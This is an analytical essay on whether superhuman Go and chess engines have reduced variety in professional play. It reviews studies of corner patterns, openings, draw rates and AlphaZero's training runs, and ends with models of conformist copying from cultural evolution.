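Choi and colleagues found that match rates rose after February 2017 on all three measures, and rose more among younger players than older ones. The younger players' extra increase was 3.1 percentage points for the engine's first choice, 2.5 for its top three and 1.8 for its top five. So a little over half of the extra first-choice matches replaced moves from outside the top five, and the rest replaced the engine's second to fifth choices. The researchers take this as evidence that players learned the very best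 moves from engines. The pattern fits copying, but it also fits better judgement, because a player who can tell the best move from a good one will choose the best more often.

Positions where the engine rates two moves almost equally would show copying more clearly. If the engine gives one move a 54.1% chance of winning and another 54.0%, a player judging on merit has almost no reason to prefer the first. If professionals began choosing the first much more often after the engine came out, they would probably be copying. Positions where the engine is wrong would be better still, because players who have only become stronger should not start making the engine's mistakes.

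The size of the gap between a player's move and the engine's is more informative than a match rate, which counts a move 0.2 points worse than the engine's and one 20 points worse as equal failures. But neither measure shows why a player's moves are close to the engine's. A small gap can mean that the player has understood the engine's ideas or that she is reading its moves off a screen. Shin, Kim and Kim give the example of a 13-year-old professional who later admitted using an engine in an online match in 2020. Her moves in that match were on average 1.02 points worse than the engine's, compared with 2.35 in her other games. The researchers present this as evidence that measuring the gap can detect cheating, but they use the same measure to detect learning.

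Deference is harder still to find in game records, because players can't consult engines during official games and any deference has already happened in private study. There is some testimony that it does happen. Choi and colleagues quote a 2021 interview in which Shin Jin-seo recalled how professionals used to replay games together and discuss which moves were errors. Once engines arrived, he said, "this replay and discussion by players became almost meaningless", because a drop in winning probability identifies the error.

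He seems to accept the engine's verdict on whether a move was a mistake, but he spends his mornings rearranging stones to find out why. A player can therefore defer to an engine about which moves are mistakes and still think for himself about the reasons. To measure how often players give up a correct judgement, researchers would have to record the players' verdicts before showing them the engine's, and include positions that the engine gets wrong.

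## What the records of professional Go show

Although game records seldom show why a professional chose a move, they show whether professionals' games have become more alike. The argument's second premise, that imitation reduces variety among experts, depends on this. Choi and colleagues found that corner patterns became far more concentrated after 2017, while Beheim found that the first moves of the game changed only briefly. A newer study examines the middle game, which neither covered.

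### Corner patterns after February 2017

For *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues collected nearly 70,000 games that full-time professionals played between 2003 and 2021. From each game, they recorded the first eight moves in the first corner where the players fought. They left out corners where one side moved twice in a row because the other had played elsewhere. They found usable patterns in 52,507 games by 1,454 players.

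For about 14 years before Leela's February 2017 update, each year's four most common patterns made up 8 to 13% of the total. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so the effective number of patterns fell from about 200 to about 20.

After the engines arrived, the share of randomly chosen pairs of games with the same pattern rose tenfold, from about one in 200 to about one in 20. Most pairs still have different patterns.

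A single pattern accounts for much of the change. Almost nobody played it before 2017, but soon afterwards it made up 18.7% of all patterns. With that share, two random games will both contain it 3.5% of the time, which is about 70% of the new HHI if the share and the HHI come from the same year. Without that pattern, the remaining games would have an HHI of about 0.023, or 44 effective patterns. So the rest of the repertoire also shrank, but by much less than the repertoire as a whole.

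Sampling error is too small to explain the rise. It inflates the HHI by roughly one divided by the number of games, which is less than 0.0004 at an average of about 2,800 games a year. The omitted corners are a more serious concern. If players learned from engines to leave a corner unfinished more often, some of the more varied games may have dropped out of the count, and the figures would overstate the convergence.

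Professionals quickly stopped using the five most common patterns of the earlier period, and four of the five most common patterns of the later period had been rare before. The new patterns are fairer to both sides than the old ones, judging by an engine's winning percentages. But players learned many of these patterns from engines, so those percentages are not independent evidence of the patterns' quality.

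Among the top tenth of players in the study, the ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of all patterns that year, compared with 4.02% in 2003. The 4.02% must be the share that these same ten patterns had in 2003, when most of them were obscure, because the four most popular patterns of 2003 already accounted for at least 8%. The increase therefore shows that players replaced old patterns with new ones, as well as concentrating on fewer of them.

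The published figures limit how much of the increase could have been replacement. The ten most common patterns can't be more popular on average than the four most common, so if the top four made up at most 13% of play before the engines, the top ten made up at most 32.5%. Among the top players, the share of the ten leading patterns therefore at least doubled, to two-thirds. This assumes that top players' patterns had been about as concentrated as everyone else's, which is reasonable because Choi and colleagues found no clear difference between the top and bottom tenths of players before 2017.

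The top and bottom players did differ afterwards. The share of the ten leading patterns of 2021 rose by 63 percentage points among the top tenth of professionals and by 50 points, from 2.48% to 52.6%, among the bottom tenth. The four-pattern share and the HHI also rose more among the top players. Top players may understand the engine's recommendations better, the explanation Choi and colleagues favour, but they may also spend more time with engines. Their patterns also partly reflect what their opponents know, because either player can leave a pattern by playing something else.

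Whatever the reason, the players who converged most are the ones whose independent opinion of an engine's move would be worth most.

Professionals also began to spend less of their thinking time on these patterns and more on later positions. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had already studied the patterns in detail with an engine before the game. The time saved is consistent with either memorising or understanding the patterns, because a player who has done either at home does not need to work them out at the board.

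### First moves since 1600

Beheim analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. Players have used only a tiny share of the 16,902 possible pairs of first moves, one by each side.

Over four centuries, the variety of these openings has risen and fallen several times. Japanese players of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries relied on a few openings that have since almost disappeared. In the early 1930s, young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically different ones, in a movement historians call the New Openings. During one five-year period between 1868 and 1945, the effective number of opening pairs reached 25.7, compared with 11.1 for the database as a whole. Players abandoned most of these experiments after the Second World War.

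Diversity recovered in the 1970s and peaked in the early 1980s. Around 1985, one opening became extremely popular and displaced many rarer ones. In it, Black and White each take the 4-4 point (four lines in from both edges) in neighbouring corners. Diversity then fell to a low in 1996 and reached its lowest point in 2012, several years before any engine could beat a top professional.

Around 2016, diversity rose moderately. In 2018, the mix of openings changed sharply from the year before, in both the first two moves and moves three to five. Within a few years, the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. Beheim also mapped the similarity of games over their first 50 moves and found that no new cluster of openings formed after 2016.

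He concludes that AI caused a modest, short-lived disruption. The evidence supports this well for the first two moves, but it doesn't show that players refrained from imitating engines. Self-taught engines favour the same main families of openings as people, so a professional who copied an engine's first two moves would often have played the same moves as before. Imitation is therefore hardest to detect in these moves.

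The rise around 2016 is also not clear evidence that engines increased variety, because diversity had reached its lowest point only four years earlier and could have partly recovered without engines.

Beheim found some narrowing a few moves further on. In one very popular opening, the two sides take 4-4 points in neighbouring corners. Players kept using this opening, but the number of common continuations grew greatly between 1992 and 2015 and then shrank in the years of superhuman engines. When the two sides took 4-4 points in diagonally opposite corners, the number stayed roughly the same. The size of the contraction is uncertain because Beheim's tree diagrams stop at seven moves and show only the most common branches.

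### From many small communities to a few large ones

Opening diversity fell for decades before superhuman engines existed, so something else must have reduced it. Beheim looks for the cause in how information travels between players. Strong players usually review a game together afterwards and discuss what worked, so a record of who played whom also roughly shows who learned from whom.

He used an algorithm that finds groups of players who play mostly among themselves. In the decades after the Second World War there were many small groups. Later there were a few very large ones, and opening diversity fell as they formed. Diversity was highest in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and has been lowest when the number of players was largest.

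A plausible explanation is that players in a well-connected profession quickly settle on the same favourites and abandon the alternatives before anyone has developed them. Before the 1990s, a Korean study group might have kept working on an opening that Japanese players had given up. Once online servers let players from every country meet and exchange ideas, such a group was less likely to stay separate for long.

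This evidence is limited because there is only one history of Go, and the number of players, the links between them and the quality of game archives all increased together in recent decades. Players will also tend to appear better connected in an archive that records more games each year. Even so, the decline before 2016 is evidence against attributing all the sameness of modern openings to AI.

### Tension in the middle game

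Researchers can count openings because many games share them. In the middle game almost every position is new, so researchers have to measure some property of the positions instead. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured strategic tension, the degree to which the fate of one part of the board depends on the others.

They start by having KataGo estimate who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. They treat each connected group of stones, and each contested empty area, as a unit. Then they place an extra stone on a random empty point and have KataGo estimate ownership again. After five such trials, they calculate the strength of the link between two units:

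w(i,j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ_i Δ_j| × √(E_i E_j) / 19

Here Δ_i is the change in expected ownership around unit i. The link between two units is strong if ownership around them tends to shift at the same time, whether towards the same player or opposite players. The first factor weakens links as the distance d between units grows, and L shrinks as the board fills up. The E terms give more weight to large contested areas and, in links between groups, to groups that are close to capture. Contested areas are linked only to groups, not to each other.

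The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. It grows when many units depend on each other at once. If six groups are joined in three separate pairs by links of strength 1, the tension is 1, and a player can deal with each pair on its own. If each of the six has a link of that strength to every other, the tension is 5, and a move anywhere affects all six.

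For each four-year period between 1980 and 2026, Cerioli and colleagues took about 150 professional games and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total was fairly stable until it began to rise in 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. Tension reached a slightly higher maximum in games played by the engine Leela Zero than in professional games after 2016.

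The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although the researchers attribute it to learning from AI. They point out that programs such as Crazy Stone were improving at about the time the rise began. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' moves after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Imitation of engines is therefore unlikely to have started the rise, although it could well have added to it after 2016. The statistical test doesn't settle whether AI contributed, because it tests for a steady upward trend over 47 years and not for a break in 2016.

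Cerioli and colleagues don't think the change happened simply because players became stronger, since tension falls with skill from beginners up to the highest ranks in their data. Beginners' games are tense because they get into messy local fights and leave many weak groups. But this compares players of very different strength, and a professional who improves may not change in the same way as a beginner who does.

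The sample may also have changed over the years. The games come from CWI's *Database of Go Games*, which is described as a collection of Japanese professional games but also has folders for international cups, several of which began after 1980. A period with more international games would include more Chinese and Korean players, whose styles may have differed from those of Japanese title contenders.

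More importantly, tension does not measure variety. A thousand copies of one game would have the same average tension as the original. The study is relevant because it shows whether professionals have come to resemble engines after the opening, but the results are mixed. In a plot of games by the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, professionals moved closer to the engines over the decades, mainly because they captured more stones. But after 2016 they built large connected groups earlier in the game, while programs in computer tournaments kept their stones in smaller groups, as earlier professionals had.

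### Why the findings are compatible

Together with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, these studies cover four different features of the game.

| What the researchers measured | Before superhuman engines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of the first two moves (Beheim) | Lows in 1996 and 2012 | Moderate rise around 2016, brief burst of change in 2018 |
| Variety of eight-move corner patterns (Choi and colleagues) | About 200 effective patterns | About 20 |
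| How early a game departs from all earlier games (Shin and colleagues) | Gradually later | Earlier |
| Whole-board tension (Cerioli and colleagues) | Stable to 2007, rising from 2008 | Peak in 2016–2019, then still high |

A single new idea could change the last three without affecting the first. In April 2017, DeepMind named an early invasion at the 3-3 point as one of the two most striking novelties in AlphaGo's recent openings (DeepMind, 2017). The 3-3 point is where the third lines from two adjacent edges cross, and a player can invade there when the opponent has a stone on the 4-4 point of the same corner.

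Suppose two professionals start on 4-4 points in neighbouring corners, as thousands had done since the 1980s, and a few moves later one of them invades at 3-3. Beheim's count includes only the first two moves, so it records a familiar opening. If nobody has invaded at that moment before, the game departs from all previous games unusually early, so its novelty score is high. Once hundreds of players copy the invasion and the replies to it, a few patterns make up a larger share of corner play. The wall the invaded player gets could also change how the rest of the board develops.

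Shin and colleagues compare the whole board, so novelty can stay high even after everyone has adopted the same idea. Two players can complete a fashionable corner pattern while the stones elsewhere form a new arrangement. This is very common, because the average game becomes unique after about a dozen moves. SmartGo's *moves to unique game*, an analysis of the GoGoD archive that Beheim also used, found that about 16% of games are unique by move 7. The analysis began with some unusual early moves in a game between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, and SmartGo expected many other players to copy them soon.

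So professionals could play more new sequences and still become more alike in the corners. None of the four studies measures how much professionals' middle games differ from one another. To measure that, researchers would need a way to judge how similar positions are when they never repeat exactly. Variety may well have survived in the middle game, since players can prepare little of it in advance.

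Professionals' errors suggest that they rely more on their own judgement later in the game. Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo to evaluate professional games and found that, after 2016, players made almost no errors of more than three points in the first 40 moves. Between moves 80 and 150, in games that were still close, errors made up about 5 to 10% of their moves.

### Did the engines cause the convergence?

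Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without engines, so they rely on timing. Corner patterns were about equally varied every year from 2003 to 2016, and then their concentration at least tripled. Any explanation other than engines would need a cause that appeared at about the same time and acted just as quickly.

The obvious alternative explanations don't explain the jump in 2017 well. Online Go servers appeared in the early 1990s, and players formed larger communities over several decades. The points that White gets as compensation for moving second became standard in the early 1950s and then rose in steps from 4.5 to 6.5. This let White play less aggressively and forced Black to play less cautiously, but the change happened gradually over half a century.

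Comparing the two main studies gives another reason to doubt these explanations. The variety of first moves reached its lowest point in 2012, so whatever had been reducing it was probably still doing so in the 2000s. Online play and larger communities may have narrowed the first moves, but corner patterns did not become noticeably more concentrated in the 14 years before the engines.

The new patterns themselves are stronger evidence of the engines' influence. Players abandoned the favourites of 2016, and a pattern that almost nobody had used became the most common. If better-connected players had simply agreed on their favourites, those of 2016 should have become more popular. Something must have persuaded professionals that players had misjudged these corners for centuries. Superhuman engines were new, had enough authority to persuade them, and recommended moves of this kind.

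The internet probably contributed to the convergence alongside engines. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) argues from Beheim's results that anyone who attributes convergence to AI has to separate the effect of the model from that of the information infrastructure through which it reached people. The years from 2003 to 2016 show what happened to corner patterns when players had the internet but no superhuman engines. Professionals have never had the engines without the internet, so no period shows the effect of engines alone. If players had learned a new pattern only from printed game records, it might have spread much more slowly, and some regional groups might never have adopted it.

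It is also hard to tell which AI system players were imitating. AlphaGo, playing as Master, won 60 straight online games, which 羊城晚报 dates to 2017. Leela was updated in February, DeepMind published AlphaGo's self-play games in May, and Leela Zero appeared in October. Choi and colleagues report pattern shares by year, so their figures can't separate the effects of these events. Because all the events involve AI, this uncertainty only slightly weakens the case that AI caused the change.

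The timing matters more for understanding what players learned. Shin, Kim and Kim found that South Korean professionals' moves hardly improved until Leela Zero and its study tools became available. If the new corner patterns were already common by the summer of 2017, players adopted them before their overall play improved, which would suggest that they copied AlphaGo's moves on trust. If the patterns spread only after October, players would be more likely to have tested them with an engine first. Monthly figures could show which happened.

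Researchers may also be able to find a proper comparison group. They could extend Shin, Kim and Kim's study of players in military service to corner patterns, and check whether conscripts kept the old patterns longer than other professionals did. They would have to allow for the small number of games conscripts played and for opponents who had already switched to the new patterns. The Go studies of variety lack such a comparison, but in online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) makes one using changes to a platform's AI feedback feature.

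### How far the second premise holds

Professional Go players became more alike in their corner patterns between 2017 and 2021, and superhuman engines were very probably the main cause. There is much less evidence that engines reduced variety in other parts of the game. The variety of first moves fell mostly before the engines arrived and rose slightly when they did. It is unknown whether middle games have become more alike.

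Even in the corners, the HHI may have risen because players worked out why the old patterns failed before adopting the new ones, rather than because they copied moves on trust. It would have risen by the same amount in either case.

The pooled figures also don't show how much professionals differ from one another. Before 2017, each professional might already have used most of the 200 patterns in circulation. In that case, engines would have shrunk everyone's repertoire without making any two players much more alike. The game records include players' names, so researchers could check this.

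The corner data end in 2021. Beheim's data continue to 2024, by which time the burst of change in the first moves had ended. Only games played after 2021 could show whether players have since started looking for alternatives in the corners.

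## What the records of chess show, and why rivals have a reason to differ

The Go corner data cover less than five years of play with superhuman engines, but chess offers a longer record. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) traced the rating of the best chess program available to players each year. By 2006 it had reached 2872, as high as any human rating they recorded up to 2021. Chess professionals have therefore had superhuman engines to train with at home for about twenty years, roughly twice as long as Go professionals. If engines steadily reduced variety, chess openings should be very uniform by now.

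### Openings over the long run

White has 20 possible first moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports how evenly players have used them since the fifteenth century. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. The entropy of first moves was 0.33 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, or about 3.7 moves. Players' first moves thus became more varied over the centuries before engines overtook them.

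*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) extends the record to 2019, using 3.45 million games played since 1971 by nearly 78,000 players of roughly master strength. The popularity of first moves hardly changed over this period, although chess engines went from feeble to unbeatable. Later moves changed more. In the Najdorf Sicilian, a famous opening in which players reach a standard position after five moves each, one of White's continuations became obsolete and another quickly became popular, while several others remained in regular use.

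This is good evidence against a general collapse of variety, but it could easily miss a narrowing deeper in the opening, as Beheim's count of first moves did in Go. Play at the very top also looks more uniform. In the world championship matches of 2016, 2018 and 2021, Black replied with the same knight move in all but one of the games that White began with the queen's pawn. However, only a handful of players contest those matches.

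Many players believe that engines are making chess games more alike. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of strong student and faculty players from 18 universities in 10 countries and presents the answers as support for this worry. The players may be right, but the survey collected their opinions and did not measure the openings played.

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert studied games between amateurs on Lichess, a free website where players can have an engine analyse their finished games. Between late 2020 and mid-2023 the site released 42 major updates, 24 of which concerned this analysis feature. The researchers compared how evenly players spread their games across openings in the 15 days before and after each update. This diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the analysis updates and rose by 0.19 after the others. It did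 not change significantly around 100 control dates. With 30-day windows, the fall after the analysis updates was 0.27 standard deviations.

Players who had made more use of the engine's feedback were also more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games, and this tendency was stronger among skilled players. In Go, the strongest professionals also converged most.

The repeated comparisons make a general trend an unlikely explanation. But the effect is small, and the researchers classed an update as AI-related if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which only loosely indicates that players would consult the engine more. Riedl and Bogert also found that feedback did not improve play on average, after accounting for the fact that people who seek it are more motivated. If so, these amateurs lost a little variety without getting better, unlike the Go professionals, who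 clearly improved.

### What chess masters copy

Lappo and colleagues mainly wanted to know how players choose which moves to copy. They start with a model in which masters pick at random from the previous year's games. If a move appeared in 60 of the 100 games that reached a position, its expected share the next year is again 60%. They then give each move i a weight that lets players depart from random copying:

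α_i = x_i × f_i(x_i/N) × exp(β_i · y_i)

A move's expected share next year is its weight divided by the total weight of all the moves. Here x_i is the number of last year's games with the move, and N is the number of games that reached the position. The function f_i describes whether players favour or avoid the move at a given level of popularity. The last factor depends on the move's average result among all players, its average result among the top 50, and how often the top 50 play it. The coefficients β_i measure how much each matters.

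Suppose a move has a 60% share, and players adopt it at nine-tenths of the neutral rate while adopting the alternatives at the neutral rate. The weights are then 54 and 40, so the move's expected share falls to 57%.

The researchers fitted the model to three positions and found a different bias in each.

- **Queen's Pawn opening.** Black's two main replies are to advance the queen's pawn or bring out a knight. Each gained ground when it was less popular and lost ground when it was more popular. This is anti-conformity, the opposite of conformist bias, and it shifted a move's share by at most 1.9 percentage points in a year.
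- **Caro–Kann.** White can exchange a pair of pawns or push a pawn past. Masters gave up the exchange partly because the people who played it kept losing, which is success bias.
- **Najdorf Sicilian.** A small pawn move at the edge of the board spread after it had brought good results to the top 50 players, which the researchers interpret as prestige bias.

Stanford University's *Study reveals how cultural factors influence chess move choice* describes the first finding as players choosing outlandish moves to rattle their opponents. That is misleading, because masters were switching between two respectable replies as each became too familiar. Together, those replies account for most of the million games in that part of the study.

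The study's model does not include engine evaluations, so it is hard to tell how much players copied engines. Engines rate the pawn push in the Caro–Kann above the exchange, so a master could have dropped the exchange after seeing others lose with it or after seeing an engine's evaluation. Edge-pawn moves like the one in the Najdorf are also typical engine ideas. Top players often have teams who analyse engine suggestions for them, and other masters may copy the top players. If that happened, what looks like prestige bias was partly indirect imitation of engines. Lappo and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a player who copies a winner from one who sees the winner's game and then studies the move with an engine.

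The model also gives each bias a single strength for the whole period from 1980 to 2019, so it can't show whether players copied differently once engines became strong. The researchers concentrated on effects that chess history could explain, so the three examples show that these biases occur but not how common they are.

The anti-conformity in chess contrasts with the finding of an earlier study of Go, led by Beheim, that players favoured one first move more as it became more popular. Lappo and colleagues suggest that engines may explain the difference. A chess player who follows a popular line risks meeting an opponent who has analysed it thoroughly at home, whereas Go had no comparable engines in the period the earlier study covered. But if engines were enough to make players avoid popular moves, Go professionals should have begun to vary their moves more after 2017. Their corner play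 instead became less varied, at least until 2021. Lappo and colleagues also mention that Go has far more possible openings, which makes preparing for any one position less useful, and this may matter more than the difference in engines.

### Steadier improvement and more draws

Bilalić and colleagues used a modern engine to grade 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by each year's top 20 players in the world, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65. Most of the improvement in play was gradual, but the young players improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no clear effect on the best players, whose moves if anything became slightly worse in 2020 and 2021.

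This is very different from the sudden improvement in Go after 2017. Chess players had already been learning from strong engines for years, so they probably had less left to gain. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game because top players know them by heart, so their study can't show whether openings improved or became more alike.

The share of later moves that matched the engine's choice rose over the decades. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* treats a similar trend, a fall in top players' errors, as a sign that they now arguably play more like engines. But as in Go, the figures would be the same if players had simply become stronger.

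The results of games changed more suddenly. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) examined 3.9 million slow tournament games from 2015 to 2023. The draw rate was steady at about 24% until early 2020 and about 28% from late 2021 onwards. Between those periods, in September 2020, the free engine Stockfish adopted a neural network, which made it about 130 rating points stronger. The draw rate rose just as much in games between the same two players with the same colours, so the increase did not come from a change in who was playing whom.

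Draws are more common between stronger players, and after 2020 players rated 2000 drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before. Ratings barely changed, because a rating measures a player's strength relative to others and everyone could use the new engine. Better preparation plausibly caused the increase in draws, but the pandemic interrupted tournaments at the same time and could have changed players' habits in other ways. The researchers had no data on moves or engine use.

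Ben-Moshe and Genesove also write that before 2020, players sometimes doubted an engine's assessment, especially in blocked positions, where long-term plans matter more than calculation. They say the neural network almost entirely removed that doubt, and players turned from questioning the engine's assessment to understanding it. They offer this as background and do not test it. If they are right, chess experts had largely stopped looking for the engine's mistakes by the time those mistakes became rare.

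Two games can follow quite different openings and both end in a draw, so the draw rate doesn't measure variety. But a rising draw rate changes what players want from an opening. A player who needs to win has little use for a line that both sides know leads to equality.

### Openings that AlphaZero found for itself

AlphaZero had no human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it still discovered all the most common human openings and played each frequently during training.

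*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* later followed this process step by step. At the start of training, the network treated all 20 of Black's possible replies to the king's pawn alike, so the four standard ones together had 20% of the probability. Their share quickly rose to 80% once the network had learned roughly what the pieces were worth. Human players began with one favourite first move and gradually accepted others, while AlphaZero began with all 20 and discarded most of them.

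Beheim took the overlap between human and engine openings in Go as a sign of independent discovery, and the same reasoning applies to chess. Some of the agreement between today's chess professionals and their engines must come not from copying but from the rules, which make some openings better than others.

But the same research shows a case where agreement is less likely to reflect a discovery. In the Ruy Lopez, White brings out a bishop on the third move to put pressure on a knight. Black can reply with the Berlin Defence, which brings out the other knight, or attack the bishop with a pawn. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points.

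| Training run | Berlin Defence | Pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two runs strongly preferred the Berlin and two the pawn move. In theory the moves differ little, so chance seems to have decided which one each network came to prefer. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports a strong preference for the Berlin and remarks that this agrees with human opinion. Someone who saw only that result could easily conclude that the Berlin was the better move.

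If every professional had studied with the second network, they might all have taken up the Berlin and believed it was the best defence. When professionals converge on moves that every training run prefers, they may well be discovering something about chess, but if only half the runs prefer a move, they are probably copying or following a fashion.

Vladimir Kramnik made the Berlin Defence fashionable by using it to win the world championship in 2000, seventeen years before AlphaZero. Until then, players had long considered it slightly worse for Black.

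### How a worse move can score better

Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both sides have checked with an engine and know to be equal. All twelve slow games in the 2018 world championship match were draws. Magnus Carlsen, who won that match in the faster tiebreak games, now promotes a form of chess that shuffles the starting position so that prepared openings are useless.

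Other grandmasters have kept the normal starting position and begun to choose moves that engines rate slightly lower. TechSpot describes a game from the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, answered the Ruy Lopez with a move that engines had long considered inferior. Peter Leko, a commentator and former title challenger, said he had not seen it in 25 years. The opponent had to start thinking for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. At the same event, Hikaru Nakamura chose a theoretically weaker, little-studied branch of a common opening and drew.

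Peter Doggers, who has written a book on modern chess, says that five years earlier players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening, and that "now they're going for surprises". A win and a draw that a journalist picked out can't show that surprises improve results on average, though there is a simple reason why surprises could help.

Suppose Black can play either a main line, which is the engine's first choice, or a sideline. White has time to prepare for only one. The table gives Black's average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

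| | White prepared for the main line | White prepared for the sideline |
|---|---|---|
| Black plays the main line | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Black plays the sideline | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The sideline is the worse move, scoring 0.04 less than the main line whether White is ready for both or for neither. But if everyone plays the main line, White will prepare for that, and then the sideline scores 0.50 and the main line 0.46.

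If too many players switch to the sideline, White will start preparing for it and its score will drop to 0.42. The two sides are in balance when White prepares for the main line three-quarters of the time and Black plays each line half the time. Both lines then score 0.48, and neither player can gain by changing. Black still plays the worse move in half of all games because surprise adds 0.08 to its score and the move is only 0.04 weaker. If it were more than 0.08 weaker, Black would always play the main line.

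Lappo and colleagues found anti-conformity in the Queen's Pawn opening, as this reasoning predicts, though other causes could produce it too. The reasoning may also help explain why the Lichess amateurs narrowed their openings. They mostly play strangers, who can't prepare for them personally, so they have less to gain from being unpredictable.

Surprise is valuable because an engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will find the best moves, which people often can't. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that human results are consistently skewed in positions that engines rate as equal. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) examined about 9,500 positions from a rapid chess world championship and found that the engine's main line involved much more uncertainty for beginners than for experts. A position with the same evaluation can therefore be worth more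 to one player than to another.

Time on the clock matters as well. Javokhir Sindarov and Gukesh Dommaraju drew the first game of the 2026 world championship match in the Berlin, by then one of the most familiar openings in top-level chess. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 1* (2026) reports that Sindarov nonetheless gained a considerable advantage in time, and that Gukesh had to find precise moves under pressure to keep the position balanced.

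Grandmasters also seem to seek complications to test their opponents. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) measures tension by how many attacks, defences and contested squares are in play at once. In human games, the early peak in tension rises with rating and is highest among elite grandmasters. In engine games, the peak falls as computing power increases. The researchers conclude that the human peak comes mainly from opening preparation, since an engine has no need to test what its opponent has studied. They infer this motive from the pattern of play, but it fits what Doggers describes.

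### Experts without opponents

This kind of surprise adds variety but little independence. A grandmaster who plays the engine's third choice has usually used the engine to check that the move is safe, so if the engine's evaluation is wrong, his probably will be too.

Even this reward for being different depends on having an opponent. A radiologist who reviews an AI's reading of a scan gains nothing by choosing a rarer diagnosis, because nobody has prepared against the common one. Without an opponent, the sideline loses its extra 0.08 and keeps only its 0.04 disadvantage. Most reviewers of AI advice are in this position, though some experts, such as fraud investigators and network defenders, face people who adapt to them and so have a chess player's reason to be unpredictable.

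If the AI is usually right, each of these reviewers will normally score best by agreeing with it. A colleague who still judges differently helps the group in the few cases where the AI is wrong, but she may look slightly worse than the others in the rest. Competition gives chess players a personal reason to maintain some variety, but in most other professions someone would have to create that reason deliberately.

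## Why copying can shrink variety: models from cultural evolution

A reviewer who agrees with an AI that is usually right is acting sensibly, and so is a Go professional who copies an engine's corner pattern. But as more people copy, fewer work things out alone, so a profession can lose variety without any of its members intending it.

Researchers in cultural evolution study how behaviour spreads and changes as people learn from one another. Many of their models are simple enough to work through by hand. They show how quickly different kinds of copying reduce variety, and how a group can end up no better off even though each person had good reason to copy.

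### Following the majority

Suppose 60% of players use opening A and 40% use opening B. If newcomers copy at random, A's share stays at about 60%. Newcomers have a conformist bias only if more than 60% of them choose A. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* that researchers have often claimed to find conformity when people merely adopted the majority's behaviour, which also happens under random copying.

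Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the standard rule for conformist bias in 1985:

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is A's current share, p′ is its share after the next round of learning, and D is the strength of the bias. The rule follows if each newcomer looks at three players. When all three agree, the newcomer copies them. When they split two to one, a random copier sides with the majority with probability 2/3, and a conformist with probability (2 + D)/3. At D = 1, conformists always side with the majority.

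When A's share is 60%, 43.2% of newcomers see a two-to-one majority for A and 28.8% see one for B. At D = 1, the third of each group who would otherwise have copied the minority follow the majority. A gains 14.4 points from the first group and loses 9.6 from the second, so its share rises to 64.8%. After six rounds, its share is 99.8%.

Even with a weak bias, the most common behaviour eventually takes over. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a slightly different formula, in which newcomers choose A with probability x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f), where x is A's share. At f = 1 this is random copying. With a weak bias of f = 1.1, a share of 60% grows only to 61% in one round.

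Go players have far more than two patterns to choose from. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend the rule to any number of variants:

p_i′ = p_i + Dp_i(p_i − Σ p_j²)

The sum at the end is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). A pattern's share therefore grows only if it is larger than the HHI, and shrinks if it is smaller.

This helps to explain what happened in the corners after 2017. Before then the HHI was about 0.005, so the threshold was a share of 0.5%. The pattern that later made up 18.7% of the total started with a share near zero. Conformist bias would have kept it rare, so something else must have raised its share above the threshold.

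After that, conformist bias could have helped it spread. With a share of 18.7% and an HHI of 0.05, a pattern gains about 2.6 percentage points per round at D = 1. In the varied repertoire before 2017, a popular pattern with a 2.5% share would have gained only 0.05 points, because a newcomer who looks at three players rarely sees the same pattern twice. This kind of conformist bias is weak while variety is high and grows stronger as variety falls. But no one has measured D for corner patterns, and a round of learning has no fixed length in years, so it is unknown how much conformist bias contributed.

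If D is negative, people avoid what is common, as chess masters did with the two main replies in the Queen's Pawn opening. When each person looks at three others, this avoidance drives all the variants towards equal shares. Denton and colleagues add that when people look at more than three, the shares may instead cycle for ever.

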